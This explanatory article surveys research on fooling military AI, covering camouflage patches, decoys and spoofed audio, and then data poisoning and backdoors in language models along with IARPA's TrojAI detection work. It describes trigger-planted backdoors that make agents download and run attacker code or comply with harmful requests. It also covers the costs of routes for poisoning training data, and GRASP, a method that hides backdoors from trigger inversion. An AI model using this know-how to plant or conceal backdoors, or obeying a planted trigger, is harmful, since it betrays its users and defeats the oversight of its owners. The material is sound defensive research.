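Zhang and colleagues at RAND built their study around a fictional contest. The United States uses AI that reads camera images, radar images and intercepted speech to search for one valuable enemy asset, which the enemy wants to keep hidden. The enemy cannot get inside American networks, so it has to alter physical objects or transmitted signals. The researchers left out decoys because of limited time and their sponsor's preference, so their conclusions cover only hiding.

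For the camera test, the researchers drove the Jeep around a desert property with patches on the vehicle or on the ground, while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the models. When they pasted the patches into digital pictures, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the patches disrupted detection only when the drone flew low. At about 100 feet, the software detected the Jeep as two separate objects, and above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

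The technical paper on the same experiment is harsher, and calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The two accounts are compatible if the patches disturbed the software at close range without ever hiding the Jeep. But the test was small, with one vehicle at one site, and none of the models had a category for Jeeps. One model often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they did not explore the possible conditions systematically.

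The RAND report estimates that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances. This figure is extrapolated from the small test to aircraft as far as 250 kilometres away. It is much less relevant to the cheap drones that now fly low over battlefields, some at about the height where the patches had an effect.

RAND ran its radar experiment entirely on a computer, adding simulated corner reflectors to vehicles in radar images. Corner reflectors are cheap metal shapes that return a bright radar echo. They lowered the model's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57% to 32%, but the score recovered to 56% after RAND retrained the model on images with reflectors. The reflectors' bright spots would also attract attention. Transmitters that feed false echoes to the radar could fool both software and human analysts, so an army that had them would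 gain nothing by limiting itself to tricks that work only on AI.

The best evidence that ordinary methods can fool AI came from sound. RAND tested software that identifies speakers from recordings in Mandarin, and the software was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds static that people can't hear, lowered its accuracy to 70%. Plain white noise lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate, which removes some of the recording's information, lowered it to 32%. RAND found that reducing the sampling rate by even 10% did serious damage and that listeners did not notice the change.

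This comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which its inventors had designed against software that transcribes speech. The attack also failed when RAND played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer method, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100% of the time over the air. However, such tests typically take place in a quiet room with the speaker beside the microphone.

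RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to American military systems than academic research implied, and that cheaper and more practical methods often existed. The speech results directly support the second point. For vehicles, that point is more of a judgement, because the report gives no results for covering the Jeep with a camouflage net or tarpaulin. The judgement is still sensible, since nets and smoke also work on human observers and require no knowledge of the enemy's software.

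### Thirty frames and three sensors

Zhang and colleagues also argued against using a patch to disguise a moving vehicle. Even if the patch hid the vehicle in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames per second the software would still identify it about once every 3.3 seconds, which they thought was enough for a good program to track it.

A weaker disguise would fail faster. If it hides the vehicle in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in one second of video (30 frames) is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

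But video frames are seldom independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from almost the same height and angle in the same light, so a disguise that works in one will probably work in the next. RAND stated the assumption of independence in a note but did not test it.

If a vehicle is hidden in 90% of frames overall, and s is the chance that a vehicle hidden in one frame is still hidden in the next, the chance of at least one detection in 30 frames is 1 − 0.9 × s^29.

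| Chance that a hidden vehicle stays hidden in the next frame (s) | Chance of at least one detection in 30 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (independent frames) | 96% |
| 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 33% |
| 1.00 (the disguise works for the whole second or not at all) | 10% |

The disguise defeats the same share of frames in every row. Published per-frame success rates therefore can't be used to work out how long a vehicle would stay hidden. There is a little evidence that failures cluster. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on toy vehicles, almost all of the average drop in the detector's confidence came from one of seven poses. A hovering drone may gain little from looking longer, while one that circles or changes height gets something closer to a series of independent looks.

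A single detection may also be too little to act on. If the software raises false alarms in 1% of frames, independently from frame to frame, about 26% of one-second, 30-frame clips with no vehicle in them will contain at least one false alarm. Requiring detections in three of the 30 frames reduces that to about 0.3%, but it also reduces the chance of catching the disguised vehicle from 96% to 59%, even if detections are independent between frames. How good the disguise has to be therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the software's owner will tolerate.

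The software also has to keep a record of what it has detected. RAND illustrated this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a crash that involved no attempt at deception. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the woman and her bicycle at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

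A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on radar, but the Uber case shows that adding sensors doesn't always prevent errors. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the woman correctly, so a majority vote among the three would have failed too. RAND recommends software that keeps a running record of each object and matches new readings from every sensor against it, regardless of how each sensor labels the object.

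### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

RAND's findings are four years old, and newer tests qualify them. Woo and Lee, who had full knowledge of the widely used object detector YOLOv3, tried to fool it by placing printed patches on and around a car. In digital images, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by about 86% on average. In physical tests, a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres worked best, reducing confidence to roughly 20 to 34% of its normal level.

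That large effect is hard to reconcile with a general claim that physical patches don't work on detectors that look from above. But the detector misses a vehicle only if the score falls below the owner's threshold, and an enemy would seldom know a military model as completely as Woo and Lee knew theirs. Because the best layout changed, attackers who relied on simulation could also pick the wrong one.

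In a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues attached decals to two die-cast vehicles and took 21 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to the heights in their simulation. The detector found the vehicle every time. With no successes in 21 tries, the decal's true success rate is below 13.3%, with 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether the decal did worse in reality. The researchers also warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

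Many other "real-world" tests also use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested printed patterns on 1:24-scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but its test used an 18-centimetre model car in front of a projected background, and too few pictures for the standard accuracy measure to be reliable. Tests on model cars reproduce the geometry of a view from the air but leave out haze, vibration and the way sunlight falls on a real vehicle.

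Some researchers are trying to make the patterns less conspicuous, because a garish patch may hide a truck from software but catch the eye of any soldier watching the video. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing designed to deceive both drone software and people, and reports much lower detection rates with several detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from a fixed set of camouflage colours, but explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers ordinary camouflage, with 303 real pictures of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage. Most were close-ups taken from the ground with the vehicle plainly visible, so they test whether software can tell one type from another more than whether it can find a vehicle.

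RAND's warnings about distance and viewing angle have held up well, but its broader conclusion now looks too strong for low-flying drones whose software the attacker knows. None of these newer experiments tested a current military system with several sensors. DARPA's SABER programme now aims to test military AI under more realistic conditions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes, much as RAND did, that many academic attacks may fail in practice and that an attacker who already has access to the computers can often do more by ordinary hacking.

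### A cardboard box, tyres and stripes

Soldiers have fooled a military AI with simple physical tricks that required no mathematics. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot to recognise people while a squad of U.S. Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

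Phil Root, a DARPA official, told this story to the author Paul Scharre for a book published in 2023. It is a first-hand official account of one informal trial, without published data, and Scharre said that it did not represent what AI could do by 2023. It still shows how little an attacker may need to know, because the Marines had no access to the model's parameters but had watched its training and could guess what that training had not covered. Jules Hurst, in a collection of articles from the Modern War Institute, cites a similar failure from a 2019 study, in which a Google model recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors once they were overturned.

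Russia may have exploited the same weakness to protect its bombers. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared seekers. Some observers thought the tyres were instead a physical shield against drones.

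In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but her quoted words describe only how tyres affect image-recognition models in general. The Defense Post (2024) reported the motive only as likely. DroneXL (2024) found that bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, still had up to 20 tyres on each wing that October. This suggests that Russian commanders thought the tyres were worth the trouble, but tyres are cheap, and none of these accounts identifies a missile that missed because of them.

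Moore's main concern was how quickly users could label pictures of the new disguise and retrain the model. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

By the summer of 2026, Russian trucks had zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures used to train drone software. He expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", though retraining would take thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) adds that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. A pilot may recognise a striped truck at once, perhaps more easily than a plain one. Humphreys gives a good reason to think the stripes could work, but there are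 no published figures on how many trucks they have saved.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Fooling an enemy with a decoy is easier than with a disguise, because a decoy may need to work only once, while a disguise has to work for as long as the enemy is watching. If the software has a 10% chance of mistaking a dummy tank for a real one in each frame, and the frames are independent, the same calculation gives a 96% chance of at least one false detection within 30 frames.

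Both sides in Ukraine use decoys widely. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) describes decoys ranging from canvas-covered wooden frames to inflatable tanks that imitate the heat and radar signatures of real ones. The crude versions can deceive reconnaissance drones from a distance, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*, but modern imaging easily exposes them.

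Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes Russian footage of a drone homing in on an inflatable decoy that looked like a Ukrainian rocket launcher. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Russian drone hit a dummy F-16 near Kropyvnytskyi, about 200 kilometres behind the front. These incidents are strong evidence that decoys waste enemy weapons, but they reveal little about whether decoys fool AI, because neither account establishes whether software or a human operator chose the target.

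American experts disagree about how realistic a decoy must be to fool software. General David Allvin, then Air Force chief of staff, said in 2024 that advanced algorithms would dismiss an inflatable F-35 unless it also imitated the aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that medium-quality decoys are good enough even against weapons that recognise targets automatically, since jamming and limits on processing degrade the enemy's view. The two claims may concern different opponents. A satellite system that watches an airfield for weeks can detect that nobody ever refuels a plane, but a small attack drone has only seconds to choose a target.

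Russia has also sent decoys into the air. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* found that a Russian drone factory was making hundreds of unarmed drones to overwhelm Ukrainian defences. Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the decoys look the same on radar as armed drones and made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. Better recognition software would not help much if it had only the radar signal. The defenders would need another sensor that could tell a warhead from the rags or foam that filled some of the decoys.

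## How can an AI system be corrupted through its training data?

Data poisoning tampers with the examples a model learns from, whereas decoys and paint target a model that is already trained. The training algorithm fits the model to all the examples and cannot distinguish planted examples from genuine ones. If an attacker adds pictures of rocket launchers labeled "truck", training pushes the model toward classifying launchers as trucks.

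If p is the share of poisoned examples, training in effect minimises

(1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poison(θ)

where L_clean is the average loss on the honest examples and L_poison is the average loss on the planted ones. When p is small and the two sets disagree about similar inputs, the honest examples usually prevail. The attacker does best with inputs that the honest examples never cover.

### What the damage looks like

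The crudest poisoning, such as adding random wrong labels, makes a model worse at everything. It is the easiest to notice because the damage appears in any ordinary test. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, repeats a claim that poisoning 3% of the training data caused an 11% drop in accuracy, but does not name the model or the task.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if a model's loss varies smoothly with the amount of poison in its training data, the harm to its performance on clean data should normally grow with the square of that amount. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the harm. In the paper's experiments with language models, the harm instead grew with a power that was not a whole number, and larger models were more sensitive. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan suspect that this happens because rare examples carry much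 of the information in real text, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

Mislabelling a single class is harder to notice. Suppose an army tests its vehicle finder on 1,000 pictures, 20 of which show rocket launchers. If the poisoned model labels every launcher a truck, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which the army might attribute to chance. The army would see the problem at once if it scored each class separately.

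A backdoor is the hardest to notice because the owner's test pictures do not contain the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers researchers have used, including faint visual patterns, single words, sentences and a writing style.

A backdoor can also require very few poisoned examples. In a simple model with a separate weight for the trigger, clean examples don't change that weight because they never contain the trigger. Each poisoned example moves it slightly in the attacker's direction. If 200 poisoned examples are enough to change the answer, they are enough in a collection of a million examples or a billion. Real networks do not keep a separate weight for each phrase, so clean data can still weaken the association, but the same logic helps explain the best-known experiment on the subject.

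### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published the largest study of poisoning up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a vast collection of text. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents.

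The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, intending to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

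The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means each token was about as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens. They gave the models 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

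A hundred documents were too few to give any model a reliable backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity had risen by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 or more for the larger ones by the end of training. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes largely overlapped.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times higher, but the attack worked no better on it.

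In smaller tests of other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

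The figure of 250 documents applies only to making a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models receive, and they found that further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence. They also placed the poisoned documents in the data themselves, and Anthropic considers access to the data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

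### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more dangerous behaviour in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic", the backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions, behave safely and do command-line work.

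The backdoor remained after all of it. The largest model issued the harmful command in about 51% of individual tries. The share of test prompts on which a model issued it at least once in 32 tries rose with model size, from 13% for the smallest to 52% for the middle model and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

This took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment used. When Hu and colleagues used only 250, none of the finished models, at any size they tried, issued the command. With 2,500, the models issued it on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main tests. These were single runs on fairly small models, but they show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

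Whether a backdoor survives safety training seems to depend partly on whether that training corrects the planted behaviour. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a trigger that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. The next stage of training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, cut that rate to nearly zero because it teaches models to refuse such requests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. When researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, the planted tendencies to produce gibberish, express slanted beliefs and leak prompts survived later training, but the tendency to answer forbidden requests persisted less strongly.

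Attackers can also target safety training. Sanderson and colleagues' attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference data. When they poisoned only the preference data, they had to poison 2% of it.

Slanted opinions seem to fade more easily with later training than triggered actions do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Instruction training on clean data then lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the poisoned text. Larger models kept less of the slant, whereas larger models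 in Hu and colleagues' work kept more of the backdoor, so a larger model is not always easier to corrupt.

In a 2026 fine-tuning experiment, *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues instructed one model to love a certain subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless (one described an API as "a software intermediary"), but models trained on them still came to favour the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of its answers when asked for its favourite. When another model reworded all the training answers first, the figure fell only to 60%.

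### Three routes into the data

Besides a working poisoning method, an intelligence service would need to get its poisoned data past the owner's filters and into the right model's training. The effect would then have to survive later training and still be present when the trigger appears. There is no public case to draw on, so the comparison below is inferred from the research.

| Route | Access | Delay | Precision | Risk of exposure |
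|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Open to anyone, but most planted text never reaches a model | Long: the service waits for the target to collect new data and train a new model | Low: many other models may learn from the same data | The text may stay in public archives, though its author can be hard to identify |
| Supplier | The service must control or deceive a company that the target trusts | Medium: until the next delivery and training run | High for the supplier's customers | Contracts and delivery records lead back to the company |
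| Person inside | Hardest to obtain | Short, if the person works on a current model | Highest: the person can see the data, filters and tests | An investigation could identify the agent |

Public data can be very cheap to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research estimating that it would cost roughly $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images in this public collection.

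Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Inserting the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take more than 12 million comments on such pages.

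These figures are rough because the researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested the filters of only one open dataset. Their comments averaged 38 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. Rewriting the text by machine, as some developers do, also removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the slanted claims.

Poisoned public data mostly can't reach an army's system for finding vehicles if the army trains it on its own drone footage, except through the open-weight model on which the army built it. The poison can also enter models that hospitals, companies and the attacker's own government use. A trigger that appears naturally only on the target's computers, like the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment, would limit where the backdoor acts, but everyone's copy would still contain the flaw.

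A supplier can provide a much larger share of the training data than someone posting on public websites. Draganov and colleagues found that hidden favouritism depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not the number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, which a contractor could achieve by delivering a complete dataset but someone posting online could hardly do. Souly and colleagues also mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but note that its feasibility is less well studied. If different companies supply the refusal examples and the preference data, an intelligence service may have to compromise both.

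The closest evidence on insiders comes from *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an experiment in which several participants trained a model together and one was malicious. The backdoor succeeded up to 94% of the time, and more than 60% of the time after safety training. It lasted only because the attacker added it gradually, since safety training erased it when the attacker added it all at once at the start. The model had one billion parameters, which is small, and an employee of a defence laboratory would face supervision that the experiment did not include.

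Whichever route it takes, the service can't predict the outcome exactly. When Hu and colleagues trained their middle model three times with the same amount of poison, the backdoor's 32-try success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. They could measure this because they had the finished models. A foreign service that had poisoned a closed military system might never learn whether the backdoor was there.

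### Filters, records and replacement

The owner can start by controlling which data it accepts. In 2025, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended verifying where data comes from and checking its quality, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find added text. Good records also let an owner remove everything that came from a supplier, but this helps only once the owner suspects that supplier.

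The more poisoned documents an attacker can plant, the larger the share a filter has to remove. In the gibberish experiment, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. A filter that removes 60% of the poisoned documents would therefore stop an attacker who plants 250, but it would have to remove 96% to stop one who plants 2,500.

Hu and colleagues' results give mixed support to their argument that filters must catch almost all poisoned documents. In their largest model, cutting the number of poisoned documents tenfold, to 50,000, reduced how often an unusual string of characters worked as a trigger from 20% of prompts to under 1%. In a smaller model trained on less text, 50,000 poisoned documents still made the trigger work on about 21% of prompts. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

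Anomaly checks work well against crude poisoning. Draganov and colleagues found that both a word-frequency test and a language model acting as a reviewer caught every example containing an odd trigger word. Neither caught more than 6% of the examples poisoned with the researchers' own hidden favouritism, about the rate at which such checks wrongly flag clean ones. Even telling the reviewer exactly how the attack worked did not help much. The researchers did not formally test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern. An army with a few thousand labelled pictures could have people inspect each one, which is impossible for a collection of billions of web pages.

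Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to the defender, who can examine the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. This argument is more convincing for a mislabelled class or a strange trigger word than for the favouritism that Draganov and colleagues planted, because that data was not easy to clean even with full knowledge of the method. If the data checks fail, the owner has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

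The owner may also replace the model before the attacker needs the trigger. An army that retrains on the same stored data may reintroduce the backdoor, while one that switches to a different supplier or open-weight model may remove it without knowing it existed. If an owner replaces its model every year, and each new model has an even chance of inheriting the backdoor, the chance that it survives three replacements is one in eight. An intelligence service that wanted the backdoor ready for a war at an unknown date would have to keep poisoning training data, risking discovery each time.

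## Can a hidden backdoor be found and removed?

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes the U.S. intelligence community's fullest public study of AI sabotage. The programme's researchers often found backdoors in fairly small models that resembled the ones they had practised on. They were much less successful at removing them, and no method could guarantee that a model was clean afterwards.

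### How TrojAI tested its detectors

NIST and the other evaluators built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters. In each round, the evaluators released a set of labelled models for practice and kept others secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. The detector had to output a probability that each model contained a backdoor.

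The first round, in June 2020, used models that classify traffic signs in street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon that made the model mistake one sign for another. The evaluators then made the triggers harder to find. Some polygons worked only in one position or one colour, and some triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. Language tasks followed in 2021 and object detection in 2022. One of the 2022 object detection triggers hid a single zebra from a model that still detected the rest of the herd.

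The 2023 rounds included reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. In one task, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A backdoored agent headed for the lava if it saw five lava squares in a cross, a pattern that could also occur by chance. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes such triggers, which exist naturally in the world but are present only when the adversary wants them to be. In a later task, other moving objects set off a simulated robot's hidden behaviour by flanking or tailing it. The last rounds, in 2024, covered large language models and the removal of backdoors.

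The evaluators also cut the number of labelled models that teams could practise on from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first round on large language models.

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). Lower is better, and a detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. Because confident mistakes raise the score sharply, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of finding backdoors. NIST therefore switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

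### Weight analysis

Suppose a model sorts pictures into five classes, and a yellow square makes it put any picture in class 3. In its last layer, the model scores each class by multiplying the picture's features by that class's weights and adding up the results. Class 3 must get the highest score for every kind of picture that contains the square, so training tends to increase its weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found this pattern in TrojAI models.

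An analyst can add up each class's weights and check for an outlier. If the totals are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.8, the gap between the two largest is 1.5, which is 83% of the full range of 1.8 and high enough to look suspicious. This check takes almost no computing and doesn't require running the model. It is probably less useful against a trigger that only makes the model mistake one particular class for another, because the target class's weights then don't have to grow as much.

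Most weight analysis in TrojAI was more general. Researchers calculated figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread for every layer of every practice model. They used these figures to train a much simpler model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, then applied it to the suspect model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a version that uses the weights themselves and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

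Comparing weights directly is hard because two models that start training from different random numbers can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. Researchers partly solved this by sorting the weights by size. For small networks that recognize handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting made results worse when the models all came from one pretrained model, because their weights already lined up. For one such design, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

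If a contractor has fine-tuned an open-weight model, the buyer can also download the original, subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version, and study what the contractor changed. But if the backdoor was already in the original, the subtraction would remove the evidence of it.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, an analyst works backwards from a suspected wrong answer to an input that produces it. He might start with clean pictures of trucks and search for the smallest patch that makes the model call all of them buses:

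minimise average L(f_θ(x with patch δ), t) + λ · size(δ)

Here t is the wrong label being tested ("bus"), and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The parameters θ stay fixed, as they do in an evasion attack. The analyst repeats the search for other pairs of classes. In a clean model, a patch that makes the model label every truck a bus usually has to be large. If a small patch works, someone may have trained the model to respond to it.

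The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes, since a model with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs. One TrojAI team cut the search time by 62 to 99% by concentrating on the classes for which the patch was shrinking fastest. Object detectors took longer to scan because the analyst also has to consider many possible boxes in each picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the competition's limit was 10 minutes. A new method, ODSCAN, reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

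Gradient search is harder to use on text than on images, because a pixel can become slightly redder but there is nothing halfway between two words. Researchers therefore replaced the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every entry in the model's vocabulary, then adjusted the weights in small steps while forcing the mixture towards a single word.

Trigger inversion, one of TrojAI's two main detection methods, can produce better evidence than the other, weight analysis, because it gives the analyst a candidate trigger that others can test, while weight analysis gives only a probability. But inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade it. Researchers in the programme developed and published a technique for doing this, GRASP, which changes how the model responds around the trigger so that a gradient search misses it.

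### Scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Summarising text | 0.77 | 0.92 |
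| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Crossing lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 0.97 | – |
| August 2023 | Crossing randomly placed lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
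| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The label "trigger inversion" is sometimes used loosely. The method behind the lava scores never reconstructs a trigger. It measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in what it observes, and a backdoored agent may show too little aversion to lava.

Weight analysis depends heavily on familiar models, as the two object-detection rounds show. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, and trigger inversion and weight analysis both scored 0.96. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. Trigger inversion still reached 0.93, but the best version of weight analysis fell to 0.75, and the version that compares weights directly scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. Weight analysis also got worse as models grew, because many small, inconspicuous changes can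 add up to a strong backdoor.

Both methods did badly on models that detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in internet traffic. This may be partly because teams had only 48 practice models in that round. The result matters for intelligence agencies because a backdoor in an intrusion detector could give an attacker access to everything the detector protects.

The scores may overstate how well the detectors work, since teams could submit new versions about every 12 hours and learn from the results. The evaluators checked for this in one image round by running detectors on a second secret set of models, and found no sign that teams had tuned their programs to the first. A bigger problem was that most detectors from three image rounds did poorly on models from the other two, although one group's later entries did better. In the February 2021 round, the evaluators' settings allowed about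 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300.

Combining detectors from different teams helped. In the December 2020 round, the best combination from a single team had a cross-entropy of 0.233, while a combination from three teams had 0.148. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 79% to 86%. A buyer with several moderately good detectors may do better to run them all than to rely on the best one.

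### Natural trojans

Some of the triggers the teams found were natural trojans, which nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. The tank finder that learned to look for snow would have the same kind of flaw.

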